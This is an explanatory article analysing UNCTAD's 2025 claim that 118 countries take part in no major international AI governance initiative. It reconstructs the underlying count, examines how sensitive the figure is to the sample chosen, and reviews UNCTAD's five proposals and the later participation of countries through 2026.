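# UNCTAD's 2025 finding that 118 countries take part in no major AI governance initiative

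## What did UNCTAD report, and where did the figure come from?

In April 2025, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) reported that 118 countries were party to none of seven major international initiatives on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance here means the principles, declarations and treaties through which governments try to steer how companies and public bodies develop and use AI. Most of the 118 belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Only the Group of Seven (G7) countries were party to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

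"Party" has a looser meaning here than in treaty law and does not imply a legal obligation. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed an initiative's text or, for one treaty, had belonged to the group that drafted it.

UNCTAD took the figure, with credit, from the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). This was the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had convened.

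### UNCTAD and the 2025 report

UNCTAD, based in Geneva, advises developing countries on trade, investment and technology policy. The finding appears in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025: Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*, in the fifth and last chapter, which covers international cooperation. A chart there, titled "International AI governance initiatives are largely driven by G7 members", sorts countries by the number of initiatives they are party to, from zero to seven.

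By that point, the 2025 report has already presented considerable evidence of economic concentration. In 2022, 100 companies accounted for 40 per cent of the world's business spending on research and development. About half of them had their headquarters in the United States and 13 per cent in China. The 40 per cent figure covers research in every industry, including medicines and cars, but *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, an UNCTAD news item about the report, presents it as a share of AI research. The news item also says that by 2023 two thirds of developed countries had an AI strategy, compared with 30 per cent of developing countries and 12 per cent of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states.

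### The seven initiatives

The oldest of the seven is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members at the time signed up in May 2019, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They agreed to uphold standards meant to make AI systems robust, safe, fair and trustworthy. Other countries may sign up later, and OECD (2024) reported that 38 members and eight non-members, including Egypt and Singapore, supported the principles by December 2023. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, treats as a political commitment that participating governments should try to carry out but are not legally required to.

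A month later the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies that includes China, India and other countries outside the OECD, adopted principles drawn from the OECD text. In the annex containing them, the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations that follow (G20, 2019). The accompanying statement by G20 ministers describes the whole annex as non-binding. Countries outside the G20 had no part in the endorsement.

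The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, is a membership body in which governments and experts run research and pilot projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. It broadly aims to develop AI responsibly and with respect for human rights. The count is based on a 2022 declaration by ministers of the partnership's member countries.

In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI systems and left each jurisdiction to choose its own approach. The text counted for this process was a statement by the G7 itself. Only G7 members could be party to it, so no other country could score seven out of seven.

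Two more texts, neither of them a treaty, came out of AI safety summits that governments attended by invitation. In November 2023, countries meeting at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom accepted a shared responsibility for the risks and opportunities of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed to cooperate in identifying those risks and to build national policies around them. Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 issued a statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity.

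The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, supplied the only legally binding instrument. Its convention on AI, drafted between 2022 and 2024, requires the states that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Countries outside Europe can join, and UNCTAD lists Israel and the United States among the first signatories in September 2024, along with the United Kingdom, the European Union and six other states. The count was based on places in the drafting group, so a country could earn its point without signing the convention, and signing alone would not earn one.

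UNCTAD describes some of the seven initiatives inconsistently. For the G7, the note under its chart lists a statement by the group's leaders, but a table on the next page lists the Hiroshima Process "Friends Group", a wider group of supporting countries. The Advisory Body had listed a statement by G7 ministers. For Seoul, the note lists the ministerial statement, while the table lists the Seoul Declaration, a separate text that national leaders adopted at the same summit. The chapter also dates the Global Partnership's declaration to 2023 in one place and 2022 in another. These errors don't affect the figure of 118, because UNCTAD copied it, but anyone recounting from UNCTAD's table would start with the wrong lists of countries.

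### The Advisory Body and its reasons for counting

The UN Secretary-General proposed the Advisory Body in 2020 and formed it in October 2023 to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. It had a secretary and 38 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish government minister for digital affairs, and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired it. Members served in a personal capacity, so the final report does not commit their employers or governments. The report records a majority consensus rather than unanimous agreement on every point.

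The Advisory Body's interim report proposed five principles for any new international institution, the first of which was that AI "should be governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". In the consultations that followed, people asked for a fuller survey of what governments were already doing and where the gaps lay. The Advisory Body responded by checking existing initiatives against its own principles, and it tested inclusiveness by counting the countries that took part. It grouped the shortcomings it found into problems of representation, coordination and implementation. The figure of 118 is its main evidence on representation.

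The figure depends on the sample the Advisory Body chose. The Advisory Body knew of dozens of forums and hundreds of guides and frameworks, and it picked seven prominent initiatives that spanned more than one region. It left out regional efforts such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It also left out the UN's own texts: a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The United Nations report describes the sample as non-UN and warns that its survey of governance arrangements was "likely to be outdated within months".

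The tally was from the start part of the Advisory Body's argument for a larger UN role. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office, all within the UN, and a finding that other forums leave out most of the world favours the one organisation that nearly every state belongs to. This does not make the tally wrong, and the Advisory Body was fairly measured about it, conceding that some selectivity is understandable while governments are still experimenting. UNCTAD, itself a UN body, used the figure for a similar purpose.

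### From "party to none" to "excluded"

The Advisory Body wrote that 118 countries "are parties to none" of the sampled efforts. In the text of chapter V, UNCTAD kept "party to none" but called the seven efforts "major international initiatives", without noting that they were a sample from outside the UN. The chart does include the word "sampled". In the official overview of the 2025 report, UNCTAD changed the wording further, writing that the 118 countries "were not represented". It also dated the situation to the end of 2024, although the Advisory Body had published its count that September and the newest text in its sample was from May.

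UNCTAD's publicity changed the claim. The press release, UNCTAD's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), describes the 118 countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions". A UN news story about the release, UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, describes them as "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". A week after the press release, Azerbaijan's state news agency, AZERTAC, carried a story from the Kazakh agency Kazinform under the headline *118 countries remain excluded from AI governance*. The newspaper Xalq Qazeti ran the story under the same headline.

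Anyone with the lists of parties to the seven texts on a given date can check whether a country is missing from all of them.

The count does not record who attended which discussions, so it cannot show that a country was absent from them. A government can take part in a negotiation and decline to endorse the result. It can also endorse an existing text without having had any say in the wording, as later adherents to the OECD principles did. UN Geneva's "altogether" is false, as the UN's own publications show. The General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, and UNESCO's member states had adopted their recommendation on AI ethics three years earlier. UNCTAD describes both in the same chapter as the figure of 118. The press release is easier to defend because it says "major", but only if the General Assembly does not count as a major forum, and it would be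 odd for a UN body to take that position.

The word "excluded" suggests that somebody kept these countries out, but the count shows only that their names are missing. The word is reasonable for the G7 and G20 texts, since outsiders could not sign them. It fits the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention less well, because both are open to countries beyond the original group. The Advisory Body acknowledged this in a footnote, and added that such openness might not widen representation fast enough. A country missing from those lists may not have been encouraged to join, may have lacked the officials to follow the subject, or may have read the text and decided against joining. Each of these reasons would call for a different remedy.

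The Advisory Body had written that many of the initiatives "exclude entire parts of the world", and UNCTAD that the Global South and marginalised communities "have largely been excluded", so the news agencies did not invent the word. Both bodies were judging the system in general. The headline applied that judgement to an exact number of countries, which made it more precise than either body had claimed.

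UNCTAD later corrected its wording and then loosened it again. Its June 2025 policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, described the countries as "not a party to any" of the major "non-United Nations initiatives", which is close to what the Advisory Body had found. In October, UNCTAD's report on its own ministerial conference, *From divides to dialogue* (2025), stated that 118 mostly developing nations "remain absent from global AI governance discussions". It gave no new count to support "remain", and the newest text in the sample was by then 17 months old.

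## How were the 118 countries counted, and what does the count show?

The Advisory Body counted how many of the seven initiatives each of the UN's 193 member states was party to. It found that 118 countries, or 61 per cent of the membership, were party to none, 44 were party to one or two, and 31 were party to three or more. Below, "outside" means party to none of the seven and "inside" means party to at least one.

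The United Nations report also gives totals for the UN's regional groups. In Africa, 48 of 54 countries took part in none of the seven initiatives, as did 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries took part in none. All 29 countries in the Western European and Others Group, which includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States, took part in at least one.

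### The rules of the count

The decision to leave out regional efforts greatly affects the count. If the Advisory Body had included those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and had treated all their members as parties, 48 African and seven Southeast Asian countries would have counted as participants, leaving 63 countries in no initiative.

Countries also received no credit solely for belonging to the European Union or the African Union. Bulgaria, for example, has only one entry, although the European Union endorsed both summit texts. This doesn't affect the figure of 118, because all 27 EU members have at least one entry of their own. But crediting African countries with the African Union's G20 membership would have cut the figure to 70. The Advisory Body had a fair reason not to do so, since the African Union joined the G20 in 2023, four years after the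 G20 adopted its AI principles.

### Rebuilding the list

The Advisory Body named only the G7 countries, the seven at the top, but its sample is specific enough for anyone to rebuild the full list from the membership of each initiative. The table below reconstructs that list. The numbers in its middle column come from the Advisory Body.

| Initiatives | Countries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
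| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| 4 | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| 3 | 10 | Belgium, Chile, Czechia, Denmark, Indonesia, New Zealand, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| 2 | 23 | Austria, China, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Kenya, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Nigeria, Norway, Peru, Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Rwanda, Serbia, Slovakia, United Arab Emirates |
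| 1 | 21 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Colombia, Croatia, Cyprus, Egypt, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Monaco, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Russia, San Marino, Senegal, South Africa, Uruguay |
| 0 | 118 | All other UN members |

The entries for the OECD principles are the 46 countries that OECD (2024) listed as adherents in December 2023. The G7 and G20 entries are their member countries. For the treaty's drafting group, the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* page lists the organisation's 46 member states and ten other UN members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) originally listed 28 countries, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI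 Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27.

According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), 24 countries and the European Union took part in the Global Partnership ministerial meeting that adopted the declaration. In the declaration, GPAI (2022) welcomed four new members: Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye. That makes 28 countries, the same number that Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* listed by name a year later.

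Counted this way, the list reproduces all eight of the Advisory Body's totals and all five of its regional figures. It could still contain a wrong name, but only if a second error in the same region cancelled it out. The African countries that take part in at least one initiative are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The ten from the Asia-Pacific group are China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, which the UN places in that group. The eight from Latin America are Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Belarus is the only Eastern European country that takes part in none.

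The reconstruction also indicates how the Advisory Body treated countries that joined late. Egypt's only entry is for the OECD principles, which it adopted after the 42 countries on AIhub's list did so in 2019. Senegal's only entry is its membership of the Global Partnership, which the 2022 declaration had just welcomed. Leaving out either country would raise the total outside to 119, so the Advisory Body must have counted both as participants. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, a month after the Advisory Body reported, and its total of three does not include the declaration.

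All of the 118 countries except Belarus belong to the African, Asia-Pacific or Latin American group, which supports UNCTAD's description of them as mostly from the Global South. They include 43 of the 45 states that the UN classed as least developed in September 2024; the exceptions are Rwanda and Senegal. But they also include wealthy states such as Qatar and Kuwait, so lack of money cannot explain every absence.

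The count gives each state the same weight, whatever its size. Six of the world's eight most populous countries take part in at least one initiative, while Pakistan and Bangladesh take part in none. The number of initiatives a country takes part in is also a poor guide to its importance in AI. China takes part in two, the same as Iceland and one fewer than Slovenia. The Advisory Body also remarked on the "uneven representation even of leading AI nations".

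### How far the result depends on the sample

Removing an initiative from the sample can only raise the number of countries that take part in none, and adding one can only lower it. The table shows the size of each effect, calculated from the reconstructed list.

| Change to the sample | Countries outside | Countries that move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | |
| Remove the G7 statement | 118 | None |
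| Remove either summit text | 118 | None |
| Remove the Global Partnership declaration | 119 | Senegal |
| Remove the OECD principles | 120 | Colombia, Egypt |
| Remove the G20 principles | 120 | Russia, South Africa |
| Remove both summit texts | 123 | Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
| Remove the Council of Europe drafting group | 134 | Uruguay and 15 of the Council's member states |
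| Add UNESCO's 2021 recommendation | 0 | All 118 |

The memberships overlap so much that removing one initiative from the sample would usually hardly change the count of 118. Removing the G7 statement, for instance, would leave the count unchanged, because all seven G7 countries also belong to the other six initiatives. It would, however, raise the number of countries that are party to every initiative in the sample from seven to nine, adding Australia and Türkiye.

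The Council of Europe is the exception. Its drafting group is the only initiative counted for each of Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Monaco, Montenegro, North Macedonia, San Marino and Uruguay. Without it, the number of countries in no initiative would rise from one to 11 of the 23 in Eastern Europe, and from none to four in the Western group. Africa's number would stay at 48. Europe's nearly complete participation thus owes a lot to membership of the Council of Europe.

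It is debatable whether the Council of Europe belonged in the sample. The Advisory Body left out regional efforts, and 46 of the 56 UN members in the drafting group were Council of Europe members. The argument for including it is that the other ten came from the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, so the text was not purely regional. Still, the choice favoured European countries, and nothing in the sample favoured African ones in the same way. If the Council of Europe is left out along with the African Union, 134 countries take part in no initiative. If membership of either organisation counts, the number is 70. The gap between Africa and Europe is large in the first case and disappears in the second.

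If every member state that adopted UNESCO's recommendation counted as a party to it, no country would be left out of all the initiatives. The few UN members that did not belong to UNESCO at the time, among them Israel and the United States, already took part in other initiatives. Counting any text with universal membership would have the same effect, so the Advisory Body had to exclude such texts to learn anything about participation in the others. The figure of 118 therefore covers only participation in initiatives outside the UN.

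### Counting from UNCTAD's description

Recounting from the descriptions that UNCTAD gave of the seven initiatives leads to other results.

The largest difference comes from the Council of Europe. UNCTAD's main text names the finished treaty instead of the drafting group. On the reconstructed list, replacing the drafters with the countries that signed in September 2024 raises the number outside from 118 to 130. Andorra, Georgia, Moldova and San Marino stay inside because they signed, but the other 12 countries that had been counted only through the drafting group move outside. Only the United Kingdom and the United States would then be party to all seven initiatives. The European Union's signature covered France, Germany and Italy, but it does not count under the Advisory Body's rules. Canada and Japan signed only in February 2025, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial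 Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

UNCTAD's table lists the Hiroshima Process Friends Group as one of its seven initiatives, in place of the G7 statement. The group began on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including Australia, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Counting the group would have given Australia seven out of seven, a score that only G7 members received. It would also have removed some countries from the 118. Viet Nam, for example, had already joined when UNCTAD published its report, having done so in December 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

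The two Seoul texts also have very different lists of countries. Only ten countries and the European Union agreed to the leaders' declaration, which is the text named in UNCTAD's table, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the ten is in Africa or Latin America. Using this declaration instead of the ministers' statement would lower the totals of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from two to one, but it would not leave any more countries outside all the initiatives. UNCTAD's confusion over the date of the Global Partnership's declaration does not affect the count, because the same 28 member countries backed both the 2022 and 2023 declarations.

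### Closed clubs, guest lists and open texts

UNCTAD counts all seven initiatives in the same way, although countries become party to them in quite different ways, and this affects whether "excluded" is an accurate word for the 118 countries.

The word fits the closed G7 and G20 texts. The lists of parties for the two summits, however, depend partly on whom the hosts invited. Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates are counted as participants only because they attended and then accepted the texts. A country could sometimes join after a summit, as New Zealand did when it was added late to the Bletchley list.

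Countries can apply to join the Global Partnership, but its members decide by consensus, so any member can veto an application. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists the conditions for joining since the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. A new member must adhere to the OECD principles, pay €20,000 a year, have experts to nominate and have a record of promoting responsible AI. The fee is small for a government, but a country with only a few officials working on technology policy may find it harder to find the experts and build up the record.

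The OECD principles are the easiest of the seven initiatives to join. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) invites countries that have not adhered to it to do so. Each of the 118 countries therefore had a formal way to join at least one initiative.

Countries outside the Council of Europe may sign its treaty whether or not they helped draft it, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. But the only non-European countries to sign in September 2024, Israel and the United States, had both been in the drafting group. The Advisory Body counted membership of that group, which countries can no longer join because it finished its work on the text in 2024.

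The record of the OECD principles supports the Advisory Body's warning that openness might widen representation too slowly. The principles had 42 adherents in May 2019 and 46 in December 2023, after Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine joined. At that rate, the 118 countries would take well over a century to join. However, some governments may have seen little use in joining.

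## Does absence matter, and what does UNCTAD propose?

UNCTAD considers it a serious loss for everyone when governments stay out of the seven initiatives. It warns that the underrepresentation of developing countries "may result in a failure of global AI governance".

### UNCTAD's argument

UNCTAD first points out that AI crosses borders quickly. A company can offer the same model almost anywhere, so people may be using it before their government knows it exists. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Facebook took about ten months to reach one million.

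A few companies control this technology. According to UNCTAD, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft hold over two thirds of the global cloud market. UNCTAD also reports that in the third quarter of 2024 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most large-scale AI computing. Large countries can try to restrain such companies, and several have opened competition investigations. A small country may lack the officials to investigate them, and the companies have less reason to cooperate with it. UNCTAD concludes that small countries may have to accept decisions made elsewhere unless governments agree on common principles.

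Developing countries supply the AI industry with minerals and with workers who label data and moderate content. If their governments have little say in the rules, UNCTAD expects those rules to neglect damage from mining, poor conditions in hardware factories and the local effects of data work. UNCTAD's June 2025 policy brief adds that this imbalance could give people less reason to accept global governance as legitimate. The Advisory Body similarly argues, on grounds of equity, that more of the people AI affects should have a meaningful role in deciding how to govern it.

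The evidence that a few companies dominate is strong, but it is less clear that small states can do nothing alone. According to *Governance Gaps* (2025), a review of AI policies by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, only the European Union, China and Peru had comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025. Peru's law shows that a middle-sized developing country can legislate. But the law mainly promotes the use of AI for economic and social development, so it doesn't show that Peru can control a foreign company.

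Joining the seven initiatives would not solve that problem either. Six of them are voluntary, and endorsing a voluntary text gives a small state no new power over Microsoft or Nvidia. Acting together might help more. UNCTAD suggests that developing countries pool their resources to get better terms from cloud companies, which they could do without joining any of the seven.

Joining an international body may also bring a country little influence. Kenya belongs to an international network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. In *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) calls Kenya's membership significant symbolic progress, but points to continuing gaps in capacity and to concerns that the network's shared tests may not reflect the world's linguistic and cultural diversity.

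The argument from legitimacy is therefore about having a say in the drafting, which the count of 118 does not measure. It is most persuasive for the closed texts. Companies based in G7 countries sell AI to the rest of the world, whose governments had no chance to comment on the G7's rules. This weakens the reply a G7 government could make, that the G7 makes commitments only for its own members.

### Effectiveness and the case for small groups

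In the United Nations report, the Advisory Body also argues, separately from fairness, that rules covering only some countries may fail to achieve their own aims. Governments may compete for business by relaxing their standards, in a "race to the bottom". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network separate from the Global Partnership on AI, says, for example, that developers might move model training to wherever data protection is weakest. The Advisory Body also fears that separate groups will create incompatible rules, and that governments will struggle to respond when a decision in one country causes harm in another.

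The Advisory Body adds that any absolute prohibition, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only if the whole world accepted it. It notes that a given AI system becomes cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems become more expensive. The falling cost of existing systems supports its case, because more countries will be able to run systems that are dangerous today. The rising cost of the most advanced systems weakens it, because only a few countries can host their development.

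Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend governance by many overlapping groups in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They call attempts to consolidate governance "premature". They argue that with several groups at work, some can fail without stopping the others, and governments can see which approaches succeed. They compare this arrangement with the internet, which has no central governing body.

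Kerry and colleagues also think it logical for initiatives to start in the G7, because its members have jurisdiction over many leading companies, can draw on wide expertise and are similar enough to agree quickly. For example, the G7 produced the Hiroshima code of conduct in less than a year. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report on how they follow it. Kerry and colleagues expect bureaucracy and geopolitical tension to slow a larger or more centralised body.

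The Hiroshima process is good evidence that small groups act quickly, but it does little to show that they can bind the states that matter, because the code is voluntary and China is not in the G7. Kerry and colleagues write that limits on military AI depend first on agreement between China and the United States. Their reasoning therefore supports using whichever small group includes the countries needed for a particular problem, which will often not be the G7.

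They also share some of the Advisory Body's concerns, accepting that differing regulations can produce a race to the bottom and that the G7 needs to extend its work to more governments to make it legitimate. They propose starting with a core group and adding countries over time. The rules would then cover more countries, but those that joined later would still be accepting a text written by others.

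Chatham House, a British think tank, sees rivalry between the United States and China as a more basic obstacle. It argues that the United States has little to gain from a treaty limiting its own AI companies, because it can pass domestic laws whenever it wants, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Chatham House suggests that lasting governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. It also warns that the UN's search for consensus can reduce an agreement to whatever nobody opposes.

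If Chatham House is right, 118 more signatures would not produce enforceable limits on the most powerful systems. But much of what UNCTAD proposes does not require access to model weights. Governments could agree on minimum conditions for data workers, or on terms for selling public data to AI companies, before China and the United States settle their rivalry. The two countries have also cooperated at the UN on less sensitive matters, and each supported the other's 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI.

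### Do the initiatives neglect developing countries' priorities?

The Advisory Body writes that major initiatives pay relatively little attention to some regions' priorities. Its examples are the governance of training data, access to computing power, help building AI skills and institutions, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict.

UNCTAD's own summary of the seven initiatives only partly supports this. It lists inclusive growth among the aims of the OECD principles, and data governance and the future of work among the subjects of the Global Partnership on AI. Mining, factory conditions and access to computing power do not appear, but the summary has only a few lines on each initiative, so the full texts may cover them.

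The Igarapé Institute provides broader but less direct evidence. It collected 734 AI policy instruments, including laws, strategies and voluntary commitments, from 78 countries and regional organisations, and recorded which principles each covered. Of these, 450 covered human-centred values and fairness and 391 covered safety, security and robustness, but only 234, just under a third, covered inclusive and sustainable development.

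These figures suggest that development receives less attention, but they are weak evidence about the seven initiatives. Governmental bodies issued 68 per cent of the instruments, many of which are national programmes and strategies. The Institute also searched for instruments on safety and alignment (making AI follow human values), which may have left out development plans. The study also contains errors. Its income table lists three instruments for upper-middle-income countries, although China, which is in that group, has 27 in the same database. The study also misreports UNCTAD's finding, stating that the 118 countries are not bound by any international AI policy instrument.

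Texts that developing countries wrote are more informative. According to Kerry and colleagues, the African Union's 2024 strategy identifies limited infrastructure and skills as the main barriers to using AI, and calls for better energy supply, broadband, data centres and computing. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China and India, issued a declaration on AI governance in 2025. Its themes included openness, AI in the public interest and sovereignty, according to Sengupta. These priorities differ from the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier AI.

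More participation might not have changed the Bletchley text. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted the declaration despite that focus. They may have had little influence over the agenda, or they may have shared the concern.

### The five proposals

UNCTAD's evidence is about who takes part in making rules, but four of its five proposals would mainly improve access to technology. Only the first, on disclosure, deals directly with rules for companies. This partly reflects what governments want. Chatham House finds that many countries in the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of regulation. Better access could also help a country develop the expertise it needs to negotiate. In June 2025, UNCTAD repeated all five proposals in its policy brief but did not name a host, budget or starting date for any of them.

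UNCTAD proposes that AI companies assess how their systems affect jobs, human rights, safety and the environment, before and after release. They would also publish reports on how the systems work and what data they use. Auditors would check this information, and companies that met the standard could receive a certificate.

UNCTAD proposes modelling AI disclosure on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, which many stock exchanges require of listed companies unless they explain why they cannot comply. AI disclosure would likewise start out voluntary and become mandatory once common standards existed. Companies that broke the rules could face fines or limits on where they can use their systems. UNCTAD recognises that small firms, especially in developing countries, might need help with the cost.

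A small country would gain information it could not obtain alone, but it would gain a say only if it helped write the standard. UNCTAD suggests discussing common requirements in UN forums such as the Global Dialogue. Enforcement would still depend largely on the countries where the companies are based, chiefly the United States and China.

The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, which predates UNCTAD's proposal, is the existing scheme closest to it. In March 2026, Sengupta described the framework as encouraging companies to publish reports on their governance and risk management, so it was still voluntary.

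**A shared computing facility.** UNCTAD proposes a shared facility for AI computing, similar to CERN, the European organisation for particle physics. CERN runs equipment that no single university could afford and lets researchers from around the world use it. Unlike a particle collider, the AI facility could consist of data centres in several countries, joined by fast networks and common security rules. Members would presumably decide who could use it, but that would give them no authority over private companies.

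UNCTAD hopes such a facility would counterbalance the technology giants. That is unlikely for the largest models, since industry estimates cited by Chatham House put the biggest cloud companies' capital spending above $500 billion in 2026. The proposal makes more sense for smaller models. Kerry and colleagues give the example of InkubaLM, which a South African company trained on five African languages.

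Two earlier efforts resemble the proposal. The International Computation and AI Network, which aims to widen access to supercomputers, planned to be fully operational by early 2025. A group of scientific advisers in the European Union had suggested an AI institute for science with sites in several places.

**Connected open repositories.** Researchers can already download a lot of free data and software, but it is scattered, and private companies run most of the newer platforms for AI data. UNCTAD wants to link these repositories through common standards and trusted hubs that check quality and security. In September 2024, governments promised in the UN's Global Digital Compact to develop open-source software, open data and open AI models.

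Rich companies can use open resources too, and they have more computing power to exploit them. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data notes that AI developers increasingly use open government data, and wants governments to set the terms for that use first. Without such terms, the repositories could widen the gap that UNCTAD hopes to close.

**A centre for building capacity.** The UN Climate Technology Centre and Network gives developing countries technical help and policy advice, and connects them with experts. An AI version could train officials as well as engineers, which might indirectly strengthen their countries' position in negotiations.

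Money is the main difficulty. The Advisory Body had proposed a fund for AI capacity-building, and an early draft of the Global Digital Compact would have had the UN Secretariat manage it. According to Kerry and colleagues, the General Assembly did not support this and called instead for international partnerships and the use of existing bodies. The United States announced its own $100 million programme, with $30 million from foreign aid and the rest from AI companies in funding or credits. China also proposed a capacity-building plan. A country seeking help might therefore have to deal with one of these two rivals rather than a neutral centre.

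**South–South cooperation.** UNCTAD wants the more advanced developing countries to share technology and expertise with others through regional research centres, joint projects and AI provisions in trade agreements. Much of this was under way before 2025. China had included AI in its cooperation plan with African countries, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had begun regional work on AI skills. The 2025 BRICS declaration also set out principles for AI governance. This could give countries a joint negotiating position as well as technology, although the most advanced partner may set the terms of the cooperation.

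### The data governance working group

In the Global Digital Compact, governments also asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. They encouraged the group to report by the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The group's subject is narrower than AI governance, but it includes the data that companies use to train AI and how to share the benefits.

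According to UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels*, the group has 27 state members and 27 members from business, civil society, universities and technical organisations. Eight of the states are among the 118: Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Cuba, Djibouti, Ecuador, the Gambia, Oman and Tanzania. They make up 30 per cent of the state members, about half the 118 countries' share of UN membership. But some have prominent roles. The Gambia's ambassador is a vice-chair, and Tanzania and Ecuador help lead two of the four strands of work, on principles and on data flows.

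The group has struggled to agree, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States opposed mentioning the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It argued that data governance belonged at the national level and that the group should share information rather than write universal principles. Countries including Brazil, Canada, Ecuador, Indonesia and Switzerland wanted to keep the compact's language on development and equity. In July the members avoided the dispute by simply citing the relevant paragraph of the compact.

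The group works by consensus. If members cannot agree on an issue, the chair describes the different views in a note, without indicating which has more support. Developing countries can therefore shape the drafts, but one state can keep a recommendation out of the agreed text.

A first draft of the report acknowledges the link between data and AI. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose representative Claire Melamed is the other vice-chair, wants the group to go further and proposes minimum standards for data work, disclosure of labour practices and ways to share the value of data with the people who produce it. These proposals address some of the problems that UNCTAD expects rules to leave out when developing countries are absent.

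The group originally planned its sixth meeting for April 2026, but UNCTAD listed it for June. UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* lists a further meeting on 4–5 November to prepare the report. The General Assembly's session lasts until September 2027, so that timetable alone did not mean a missed deadline.

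## How many countries are still outside, and do the newcomers have influence?

By the end of July 2026, 47 of the 118 countries had endorsed a new AI governance text from outside the UN, and 71 had not. Most of the 47 endorsed the New Delhi declaration or the Shanghai treaty. These texts spread much faster than the OECD principles did. It is harder to show that the newcomers have affected what the texts contain.

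### The updated count

The count below keeps the Advisory Body's rules, under which three texts since 2024 clearly qualify.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, part of the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. The list of signatories in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes four of the 118 countries: Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. The United Kingdom and the United States are not on the list.

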